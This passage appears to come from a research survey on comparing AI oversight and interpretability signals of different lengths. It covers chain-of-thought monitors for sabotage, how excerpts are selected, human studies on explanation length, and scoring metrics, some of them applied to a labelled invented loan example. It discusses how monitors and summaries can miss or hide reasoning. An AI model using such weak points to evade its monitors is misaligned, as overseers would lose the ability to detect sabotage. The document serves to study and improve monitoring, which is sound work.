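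Yeadon and colleagues ran something close to this by revealing their physics solutions to monitors one step at a time. Balanced accuracy was 61.4 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for monitors that read the whole solution at once. They caution that the two conditions do not match on information or cost. The step-by-step monitor judged separately after every step, and a single alarm flagged the whole solution, so longer solutions gave it more chances to raise a false alarm.

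Truncation can also improve a monitor's accuracy. A 2026 study, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that language-model monitors often did better with less information.

An equal-length comparison gives the monitor, for example, 500 tokens from the beginning, middle or end of the same chain of thought. A random excerpt provides a baseline for how much 500 tokens help. A stricter control uses text of the same length about something else. Carlon and colleagues tested this on the reasoning model itself, replacing its partial reasoning with equally long reasoning about another question and then making it answer. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b, so the benefit came from the reasoning's relevance to the question, not its length.

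In their main experiments, Carlon and colleagues compared the answers available from two runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens, a point they call a matched horizon. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings, and the researchers stopped each high-effort run where the lower-effort run had finished by itself. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

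When the researchers stopped every run at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort setting's advantage came from questions on which its run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Those questions added 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead, while questions on which both runs were unfinished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, with no clear difference in accuracy between the two settings. The lead therefore doesn't mean that low effort produces better reasoning token for token. High effort could still end up more accurate if allowed to finish.

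Telling Qwen3-14B in the prompt to be concise and reach a usable answer early raised its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on a broad multiple-choice test. The gain was still 2.7 points among pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction changed the reasoning as well as the stopping time. Announcing a token limit in the prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12 to 17 per cent but gave no consistent accuracy gain at the same position.

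These figures measure whether the model had the right answer, not whether a monitor could judge it. The same design would work for monitors if the experimenter gave both of them partial chains of thought. Finished and unfinished runs would need separate scores, because at 512 tokens the lower-effort run had finished while the high-effort run continued in 13.5 to 73.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and task. In those pairs, one monitor would read a complete argument and the other a fragment, even with the same token limit.

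### Who chooses the excerpt

Choosing a short excerpt can require a great deal of information. To find the sentences that most affect a model's final answer, Bogdan and colleagues reran the model 100 times from each sentence and compared the answers when it wrote that sentence with the answers when it wrote something different in meaning. Their chains of thought averaged 144 sentences, so the method takes about 14,400 reruns per chain. If a rerun is on average half as long as the original, the total is about 30 million tokens. The ten highest-ranked sentences would total about 290 tokens, so a comparison that counted only the excerpt would leave out nearly all the tokens generated to choose it.

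The ranking also depends on how one defines importance. Bogdan and colleagues also tried interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately. Calculations then ranked highest, because they brought the model closer to an immediate answer. With full reruns, plans and changes of direction ranked higher, since an earlier plan often determines which calculations follow. Two researchers could therefore choose different excerpts of the same length from the same text, and both could reasonably say they had picked the important part. The main analysis covers only 20 chains of thought on ten maths problems, so the ranking of sentence types may not hold for other kinds of task.

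Choosing excerpts by reading alone takes much less computation but is less reliable. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, estimated how much each step of a maths solution changed the probability of the model's final answer. In one solution, two steps that mentioned a possible mistake looked almost alike, but one left the probability unchanged and the other raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. In solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2 per cent of steps had a clear effect of at least 10 percentage points.

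Du and colleagues then trained language models to find these steps from the text. Of the steps that the stronger model ranked in the top 0.5 per cent, 55 to 60 per cent mattered in solutions with a wrong answer, about as many as the noise in the labels allowed. In solutions with a correct answer, only 8 to 16 per cent did. A monitor that relies on such a selector would get its worst excerpts when the output looks fine, which is when the reasoning would help it most.

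Even if sentences are ranked perfectly by their influence on the answer, an excerpt of the top-ranked ones might omit what a monitor needs. When Du and colleagues added a suggested answer to the prompt, only 15 per cent of responses had any step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with 58 per cent without the suggestion. The model's answer was usually fixed before it began to reason. A sentence such as "the expert thinks the answer is B" would then rank low, although a monitor for undue influence should see it.

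The company that runs the model may also choose what the monitor reads. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes access to the raw reasoning from access to a summary or an explanation written for users. It warns that a summary can omit hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Sentences that changed direction were among the most influential in Bogdan and colleagues' reruns, so a summary that omits them could lose more than a random excerpt of the same length.

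A selector who knows the correct verdict can leak it through the choice of excerpt. Suppose the selector sends the monitor the sentence about debts when a loan decision broke the bank's policy, and the sentence about time in the job when it did not. Neither sentence is incriminating, but a monitor trained on such excerpts could learn the pattern and get every case right. To avoid this, the selector should not know the verdict, and the comparison should include random excerpts of the same length. If the selector can rerun the model, the rival monitor should get the same number of reruns, with no restrictions on how they are used.

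## Experiments with people: what longer explanations do

A language model can read a 4,000-token chain of thought in seconds, while a person needs more than ten minutes. A longer signal therefore takes more of a human reader's time and attention, even when it helps. Several experiments have measured this effect, and in some of them people who saw more of a model became worse at noticing its mistakes.

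### New concepts take longer than extra lines

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) separated three things that tend to grow together in a long explanation: its size, the number of new concepts it introduces and how often it repeats relevant terms. Their explanations were lists of if-then rules about aliens. One rule might be that an alien who is nodding on a sunny day wants vegetables and grains. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, and each question concerned a different alien, so they had to rely on the rules.

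Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to work out the recommendation for a given alien. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fit the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. Lage and colleagues ran each experiment twice, once about meals and once about medicines. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall on a question.

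| What varied | Values tested | Extra seconds per step (medicines, meals) | Extra difficulty per step, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the list | 2, 5, 10 | 1.2, 1.0 per line | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Terms in each rule's output | 2, 5 | 2.4, 1.6 per term | 0.12, 0.12 |
| New concepts | 1, 3, 5 | 6.0, 5.9 per concept | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Repeats of relevant terms | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.9, 0.9 per repeat (not significant) | 0.06, 0.07 (not significant) |

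Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. The comparison is not quite even because, according to the longer report of the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer but could skim the list for the lines that applied.

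People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rule spelled it out in full. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The two versions express the same logic, so they are informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense. The delay suggests that a list of SAE features, each with its own label to interpret, may take longer to use than an equally long list of words from the input.

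None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, which probably made people spend more time instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, people under time pressure tended to guess, so the same extra text might lower accuracy in a job with a deadline.

A longer list of rules describes a more complicated model, so these results do not show whether people benefit from knowing more about the same model. Testing that requires keeping the model's behaviour the same while varying how much of it people see.

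### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same rounded prediction for all but one test apartment.

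In the first experiment, between 247 and 256 people saw each of the four versions, and another 252 had no model. For each test apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, so seeing all of a more complicated model didn't help people even to predict its output.

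The model also had a known weakness. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen a formula corrected this price less than people who had seen only predictions. Three further experiments tested how general the problem was.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the price? |
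|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

A researcher who chose among the four versions by simulatability alone would pick the two-feature formula, although showing the formula made this mistake harder to catch. A reader scores well on simulatability by predicting whatever the model does, including its errors. To catch an error, the reader also needs an independent idea of the right answer. People in the black-box groups apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses of its prediction were too low. This hurt their simulation scores but may have helped them give a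 more sensible price.

The same could happen with the bank's loan model. Suppose an applicant enters a year's income in the field for monthly income. A reader who has learned the bank's rule will correctly predict an approval and get full marks for simulation, perhaps without noticing that the income is implausible. A comparison of oversight tools therefore needs to include cases in which the model is wrong, as Hase and Bansal do, and to score separately whether readers notice the error.

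Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information and so made them overlook the strange layout. The warning's success fits this explanation but does not show that the amount of information was the problem. The gap still appeared in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model with its very short formula. The formula may instead have drawn attention away from the apartment or made the prediction look better founded than it was. The third experiment suggests that having people make their own judgement first could help, without any change to the signal.

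### Placebo explanations

When people do better with an explanation than without one, the cause may be its content or merely having something to study. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested this with a placebo, a bar chart of random feature importances.

The researchers showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. Both would be used on New York listings, but one was trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data, so the New York model was the right choice. Some people saw random feature importances. Others saw the weights of one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso) or scores from SHAP, a Shapley method, for a more complex model. All the charts had the same design. The experiment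 used two sets of features, a basic set of 19 and a "sparse" set with eight more, most of them categorical.

| Explanation | Correct choices, basic set | Correct choices, sparse set | Overall | Overall difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% | n/a |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% | −3.9 points |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% | −0.6 points |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% | +6.8 points |

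Only SHAP clearly beat the placebo overall, and its advantage came from the sparse set. With about 100 people per group making ten choices each, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

The placebo's 60.2 per cent is surprising because its chart contains no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people used the error figures displayed with the explanations, despite instructions not to rely on them. Always choosing the model with the lower displayed error would have been right in six of the ten sparse comparisons and five of the ten basic ones, which closely matches the placebo results. SHAP's score on the sparse set is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 points above the placebo.

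A group with no explanation could also have used the displayed error, so it would control for that clue but not for the chart itself. A placebo gives people the same number of bars in the same format, and about the same reason to feel that they have evidence. Any difference between a placebo and a real explanation should therefore come from which features the bars show and how long the bars are. Dhaini and colleagues' shuffled explanations were a similar control for language-model readers.

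A study with a placebo still needs a group that sees no explanation, because random bars may mislead people. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 60-person study in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well a system performed. A tool could beat such a placebo and still leave its users worse off than if they had seen no explanation. Dinu and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they could not check for this.

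They also varied the number of features in the chart from one to 19 and found no evidence that this number affected people's choices. Many of the charts contained little useful information for this task, so the result does not show that length never matters.

### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) tested the amount and relevance of information separately in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, using tasks in which they could calculate both. Participants planned a route across a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward. The explanation was a map that merged the squares into one to eight regions, coloured by reward.

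A map's complexity is the number of bits it conveys about the squares. A map with one region conveys no bits, and a map with eight equally likely regions conveys three. A map's distortion is the average squared error of the best possible guess at each square's reward, given only the square's region. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others grouped them by row or column. A map of vertical strips can convey as many bits as one that groups similar rewards, but it is much less useful for finding a good route.

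The analysis covered 45 of the 51 participants. On a grid with randomly scattered rewards, lower distortion was associated with better rankings of the squares (a correlation of −0.83) and better routes (−0.68). Higher complexity was associated with a heavier self-reported workload on a standard questionnaire (0.53). On a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, the results for understanding were similar, but the link with workload was weaker and could have been chance (0.23). Across both grids, each additional bit was associated with about 34 more points of workload, starting from about 80.

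So irrelevant bits seem to add to the workload without much benefit. The main analysis did not test whether an irrelevant map was more tiring than a relevant one of equal complexity, so distortion might also add to the workload.

In a second experiment, rewards depended on colours, and people planned their route on a grid separate from the map. Lower distortion was still associated with better rankings, but no longer clearly with better routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that people struggled to carry information from one display to the other, and that some found the best route by luck. So even a signal's size in bits doesn't measure the effort the reader needs to use the display.

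### People may prefer detail that does not help them

Longer explanations can score well when people rate their own understanding, whether or not they improve judgement. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people descriptions of the data used to train AI systems. The descriptions were either summaries or detailed accounts, with or without progressive disclosure, in which the reader opens further information on demand. Detailed accounts raised people's trust and their sense of understanding. People preferred them even though they also raised cognitive load.

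Anik and Bunt report in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026) that the load remained moderate, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale for the detailed accounts. They warn that people may have overestimated their own understanding. Anik and Bunt tried to measure actual understanding by asking people to critique each system, but the same information could support different critiques. People also read the detailed accounts selectively, which may have left them with an incomplete understanding.

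People felt they learned more with progressive disclosure, but it did not reliably reduce their load. With only 32 participants, the study is weak evidence that progressive disclosure cannot reduce load. A project page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), reports that it reduced the load of detailed accounts to that of summaries, which contradicts the published abstract.

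Extra material does not always make a task feel harder. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people reported less mental demand when they had explanations. For those who received rules, the average fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100, though practice may account for some of the drop if the phase without explanations came first. A structured layout can also reduce the delay that explanations cause. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small screens, unstructured explanations delayed people's choices more than twice as much as structured ones, but there was no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the AI.

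### Matched length and reliance on AI

A larger recent experiment varied the style of explanations while keeping their average word counts and reading levels similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A quarter of them saw nothing else, and the rest also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

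Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but people given neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people given only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time. If people followed it five points more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy would rise by only two points, which a study of this size could easily fail to detect. The result is therefore better evidence that explanations made people less discerning than that explanations had no effect on accuracy.

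Matching the word counts makes the three styles comparable, but it does not explain why having an explanation increased reliance compared with having none. Any fluent paragraph might have had the same effect. A placebo would help test this too, such as a paragraph of the same length that restates the facts of the case without arguing for the prediction.

The time people had also differed. Explanations appeared word by word, and response time was measured only after the text was complete. At the average speed described in the paper, a 160-word explanation would take about ten seconds to appear. Even so, people with extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to answer after the text had finished, although the word counts were equal.

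### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experimenters can use language models as readers thousands of times at low cost, but the models may not respond to long signals as people do. In interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), exhausted users described working on autopilot, and observers noted that users often read only the first sentence of a long text. A language model that starts each case afresh does not get tired over a shift. It can still do worse with more text, as GPT-5-mini did in Hong and Roth's test and AuditBench's agents did with Petri's summaries, but the length at which a model starts to do worse does not predict the length at which a person would.

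People also learn from one case to the next. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen the two-feature formula made estimates closer to the model's predictions, even before seeing those predictions. They had probably absorbed the formula from earlier apartments. A language model that receives each case separately cannot learn this way, so it may undervalue a long explanation that a person would read once and then remember.

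Prior knowledge also differs. Lage and colleagues removed most of it by asking about aliens. The language-model readers used by Poché and colleagues were often given a familiar task and solved it themselves. A language model was also probably trained on many papers about attribution scores and SAE features, while a loan officer may never have seen either. The model might therefore do well with a signal that the officer could not interpret.

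Dinu and colleagues found that people differed in their ability to use the charts, perhaps because of their experience with data. Repeated runs of a single language model do not reproduce these differences, so averaging them only reduces random variation.

Direct comparisons give limited support for substituting language models for human readers. Hase and colleagues' own judgments of whether an explanation had helped agreed only weakly with T5's, though T5 is much older than the language models used as readers today. A better test would give people and a current language model the same signals, including a placebo, at several lengths and check whether both rank the tools in the same order. If only a language model will read a tool's output, the test doesn't need human readers. If a loan officer will have two minutes per case, the test should include people working under that limit.

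## Proposals for putting signals of different size on one scale

Researchers who want to compare tools for readers in general, rather than for one loan officer with a fixed time limit, need a way to compare a single number with 500 tokens of text. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and listed parsimony (roughly, keeping an explanation short) as one of seven separate qualities, alongside fidelity to the model. The list doesn't specify how much a longer explanation must add to be worth its length. Six proposals address this question, and they can rank the same tools differently.

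### One experiment with several winners

Suppose readers answer yes/no questions about the bank's loan model, such as whether three years in the job would have reversed a refusal. The two answers are equally common. Readers who see only the application form get 60 per cent right. Other readers see the form and one of three signals, which are a probe score with its label (5 tokens), an attribution list for all ten fields (50 tokens) and a verbaliser's description (500 tokens). The experimenter repeats the test with different token limits, cutting off any text beyond each limit. These invented results are gains over the 60 per cent, in percentage points.

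| Limit in tokens | Probe | Attribution | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 200 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 500 | 4 | 15 | 22 |

The next table shows ten ways to score this experiment. Some rows need further invented measurements, which appear below with the proposals that use them. The last column ranks the probe (P), attribution list (A) and verbaliser (V) from best to worst.

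| Way of scoring | Probe | Attribution | Verbaliser | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the full signal, in points | 4 | 15 | 22 | V, A, P |
| Gain with a cap of 50 tokens | 4 | 15 | 3 | A, P, V |
| Gain per token | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.04 | P, A, V |
| Average gain over limits from 0 to 500 tokens | 4.0 | 14.3 | 12.6 | A, V, P |
| Gain beyond that from filler of equal length | 4 | 15 | 23 | V, A, P |
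| Gain beyond that from another applicant's signal | 4 | 10 | 8 | A, V, P |
| Information per question, in bits | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.07 | A, P, V |
| Information per minute, in bits | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.19 | A, P, V |
| Net value if a right answer is worth €5 | €0.19 | €0.65 | €0.20 | A, V, P |
| Net value if a right answer is worth €20 | €0.79 | €2.90 | €3.50 | V, A, P |

### A common cap in tokens

The simplest proposal is to give every tool the same maximum length and compare the gains. This is the right test for a reader who cannot take in a longer signal, for instance because it has to fit on a small screen.

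In the example, a cap of 50 tokens leaves the attribution list whole and removes nine tenths of the verbaliser's text, so the verbaliser falls from first place to last. A cap of 500 tokens would restore its lead. Caps favour compact formats because a list of field names and scores uses almost no tokens on grammar, while a description may need its first 50 tokens to establish that a credit decision is coming. Cutting off the text is also a poor test of what a verbaliser could do in 50 tokens. A fairer test would let its developers train or prompt it to write a description of that length.

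A cap works better when all the signals come in the same unit. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares maps of the parts of a picture that a vision-language model relied on to answer a question. The test divides the picture into 64 squares, greys out the eight that a map ranks highest, and counts how often a correct answer changes, so every map removes 12.5 per cent of the picture. On questions about text in pictures, the paper's own maps changed 53.4 per cent of the answers. Occlusion, which scores each square by greying it out alone, changed 48.8 per cent, and the best attention map changed 18.8 per cent.

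The cap limits only the size of the region, not the number of queries to the model. The paper's method uses 16 queries per map, while occlusion uses 65 and attention uses one. Extra queries therefore cannot explain the method's lead over occlusion, but they might contribute to its lead over attention.

### Gain per token

Dividing the gain by the length seems to remove the advantage of longer signals:

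gain per token = (accuracy with the signal − accuracy without it) / tokens in the signal

The probe gains 4 / 5 = 0.80 points per token, far more than the verbaliser's 22 / 500 = 0.044. This ratio is useful if many separate cases must share the same token limit. With 500 tokens, an auditor could read probe scores for 100 applications and gain 4 points on each, or read one description and gain 22 points on a single application.

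The ratio is misleading for one application. Readers start at 60 per cent accuracy, so no signal could add more than 40 points, and reading the same probe score 100 times doesn't add 400. A one-word hint that raised accuracy by 1.5 points would score higher than all three tools on this ratio, but the reader would still get nearly two in five questions wrong.

Ratios are also unstable for short signals. If each gain has a margin of error of 3 points either way, the probe's ratio could be between 0.2 and 1.4, while the verbaliser's stays between 0.038 and 0.050. An unlucky sample could therefore move the probe from first place to second.

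A better ratio is points gained per additional token. Moving from the probe to the attribution list adds 11 points and 45 tokens, or 0.24 points per token. Moving from the attribution list to the verbaliser adds 7 points and 450 tokens, or 0.016 points per token. Whether those 7 points justify the extra reading depends on the stakes, which neither ratio includes.

### Curves over a range of budgets

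An experimenter can avoid choosing a single cap by measuring the gain g(b) at several limits b and averaging over the range. With B as the largest limit, the average is the area under the curve divided by B:

average gain = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ g(b) db

Joining the measured points with straight lines gives an average gain of 14.3 points for the attribution list and 12.6 for the verbaliser, because the list reaches its full gain at 50 tokens and the verbaliser needs 500. This ranking depends on the choice of largest limit. If the range ran to 1,000 tokens and no tool's gain changed further, the averages would be 14.7 and 17.3, putting the verbaliser ahead. The curve is more informative than the area under it because it shows the token limit at which the lead changes.

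Deletion tests can use the same approach, by removing more and more of the input and measuring the area under the resulting curve. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, apply it to circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to account for how the model does some task. To test one, the researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with the activity produced by an altered input, for which a different answer is usually right. They then measure m, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. The faithfulness of a circuit C is:

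f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is replaced. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, −2 for the empty circuit and 1 for the circuit being tested, the tested circuit's faithfulness is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

The benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections, and computes two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. The two scores can rank circuits differently because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can do better than the whole model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 scores better on CPR than one with 0.9, but worse on CMD because it is 0.3 away from 1 instead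 of 0.1.

Small circuits have little effect on either score. Seven of the ten sizes are 10 per cent or less, but the benchmark computes the area on a linear scale, so together they have only about 15 per cent of the weight. A method with perfect faithfulness at all seven would gain about 0.15 on CPR over a method with none. The other method could make up that difference with faithfulness 0.25 higher at just two sizes, 20 and 50 per cent. People are most likely to inspect small circuits, so a researcher who wants circuits for people to read should look at the left end of the curve or compute the area on a logarithmic scale.

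Circuit size also needs a common unit, since some methods select whole components and others select single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, counts one neuron out of the d in a component as 1/d of that component's outgoing connections. This makes circuit sizes comparable as shares of the model, but circuits of equal size can still differ in how easy they are to understand. For example, 4,000 neurons scattered across the model could count as no larger than one component.

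*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare RelP, the best white-box tool in Pando, with earlier attribution methods on Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a flaw in CMD. Mueller and colleagues intended CMD to reward finding components with a strong harmful effect, but a method that correctly finds them will put them in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness and makes CMD worse.

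### Controls of equal length

Instead of rescaling the gain, an experimenter can subtract what readers gain from a control of the same length, such as a placebo or a shuffled explanation. The result depends heavily on what the control contains.

Suppose that 500 tokens of neutral filler lower the loan readers' accuracy by 1 point by distracting them, while filler as short as the other two signals has no effect. The verbaliser's description then gains 23 points over its control and still ranks first. Now suppose the control is instead the same tool's output for another applicant, and that readers gain nothing from this control for the probe score, 5 points for the attribution list and 14 for the description. Subtracting these gains leaves 4 points for the probe score, 10 for the attribution list and 8 for the description, so the attribution list ranks first.

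The second control removes too much if the reader's task is to understand the model. A description of another application may correctly reveal that the model gives most weight to time in the job and debts, which helps the reader understand its decisions about every applicant. Subtracting that information leaves only what the verbaliser adds about the particular case.

Comparing against random features tests a different possibility, that highlighting any words would help. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that LIME ranked highest raised accuracy by 10 points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). LIME's choice of words can therefore account for only about 3 of the 10 points, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

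An experimenter testing prompts can use paraphrases as the control. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) had models predict which of two online arguments had changed someone's mind. Their method analyses each argument with six prompts, one for each persuasion strategy, and averages the six scores. The control uses a generic prompt and five paraphrases of it. These six prompts are longer than the strategy prompts but mention no strategies. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

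| Model | One short generic prompt | Six long generic prompts | Six strategy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

Labruna and colleagues conclude that longer prompts do not explain the method's success, since it beats the control on every model, but the strength of that evidence varies widely. For Gemini 1.5, the method leads by 0.12 points, or one of the 807 test pairs. For Llama, the method beats the short prompt by 7.2 points and the control beats it by 4.0, so more than half of the method's advantage came with longer and more numerous prompts.

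On Gemma, by contrast, the long prompts did worse than the short one, so the method leads the equal-length control by 5.2 points but the short prompt by only 1.6. A poor control can make a method look better than a plain comparison would. Researchers should therefore report both baselines and credit the method only for its gain over the better one.

### Information units

Measuring signals in bits avoids counting tokens. In practice, this requires estimating usable information, the amount a reader of limited ability can extract.

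One estimator, REV, comes from Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*. It is meant to measure how much a written rationale adds to a sentence that merely restates the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, that baseline sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For an input x, an answer y, a rationale r and a baseline sentence b:

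REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The evaluators g and g′ are language models trained to predict the answer. The input to g is the rationale and the baseline, and the input to g′ is the baseline alone. If the rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log 1.6, or 0.47 in natural logarithms. If the rationale lowers that probability, the score is negative.

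Chen and colleagues checked REV against human judgements on 230 questions. REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as people did, but an older measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, did not. REV also gave low scores to sentences that only restate the answer, which the older measure scored highly.

REV does not measure whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning that two language models wrote before answering everyday questions. GPT-3 answered 77 per cent correctly and LaMDA 59 per cent, but LaMDA had the higher average REV score, 0.99 against 0.92. An overseer who chose between them by REV would pick LaMDA, which was wrong more often. Another problem, raised in *RORA* (2024), is that the baseline sentence itself leaks the answer. If the evaluator already gives the answer a probability of 0.98 from the baseline alone, even a perfect rationale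 can add no more than 0.02.

A raw score in bits also depends on how well readers judge a signal's reliability, not only on what the signal contains. Suppose that the loan readers state a probability with each answer, and that those with no tool, with the probe or with the attribution list are about as confident as they should be. Readers with the list, for example, are always 75 per cent sure and are right 75 per cent of the time. The list then adds 0.16 bits per question and the probe adds 0.03. The verbaliser's fluent text makes its readers 98 per cent sure, but they are right only 82 per cent of the time. Logarithmic scoring penalises confident errors so heavily that the verbaliser scores −0.07 bits. If the experimenter corrected these readers' stated confidence to 82 per cent, the same answers would give a gain of 0.29 bits and the verbaliser would come first.

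#### Bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, divide information by the time a person needs. Their information transfer rate is:

ITR = I(H; M) / t

The rate is I(H; M)/t, where I(H; M) is the mutual information between people's answers H and the model's predictions M, and t is the average response time. It measures how quickly people can reproduce a model's decisions. A long signal lowers the rate only if people take longer to answer, and response time measures the burden on them more directly than a word count does.

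In one study, researchers asked online workers to classify texts with or without highlighted words. The workers never saw the model's predictions. The highlights came from LIME or from COVAR, which ranks words by how strongly they vary with the model's predictions. Each method highlighted exactly three words, so the signals matched in size. For film reviews, the information rate was 0.020 bits per second without highlights, 0.045 with LIME and 0.072 with COVAR. As a check, the researchers highlighted random words in book descriptions, and the rate fell by 4.5 per cent compared with no highlights.

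Changing the unit also changes how large an improvement looks. With COVAR, workers' accuracy on film reviews rose from 78.0 to 84.5 per cent, and their average time fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. Measured as an information transfer rate, the same improvement is 260 per cent. Faster answers account for a factor of about 1.3 and additional information for about 2.7.

A high rate can also reflect errors that people share with the model. Schmidt and Biessmann divided the rate measured against the model's predictions by the rate measured against the true labels. For film reviews with COVAR, the ratio was 1.2, so people's answers followed the model more closely than the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as excessive trust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) objects that the ratio measures agreement with the model rather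 than whether people choose to rely on it. On either interpretation, an overseer who wants to catch the model's mistakes should not choose a tool by this rate alone.

In the loan example, suppose each question takes 10 seconds to answer, plus 1 second to read the probe score, 10 to read the attribution list or 90 to read the verbaliser's description. Assuming that errors are equally common in both directions, the rates are 0.31, 0.57 and 0.19 bits per minute. The verbaliser is barely better than having no tool, which gives 0.17. But if the reader reads each signal once and uses it to answer 20 questions about an applicant, the rates become 0.34, 1.08 and 1.32. The verbaliser then has the highest rate, which a test with one question per signal would not show.

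### Value for a decision

The last proposal measures signals by how much they improve a specific decision. Guo and colleagues define three quantities, including R and B. R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each outcome follows from each set of facts. B is the average score of actual people.

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(A)

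behavioural value = B(with the explanation) − B(without it)

X stands for the details of the case, ∅ for no information beyond base rates, and A for the decisions people make without the explanation. The theoretic value is the most that good use of the case details could add. The human-complementary value is the part of that value that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is what the explanation actually achieves, which an experiment can measure.

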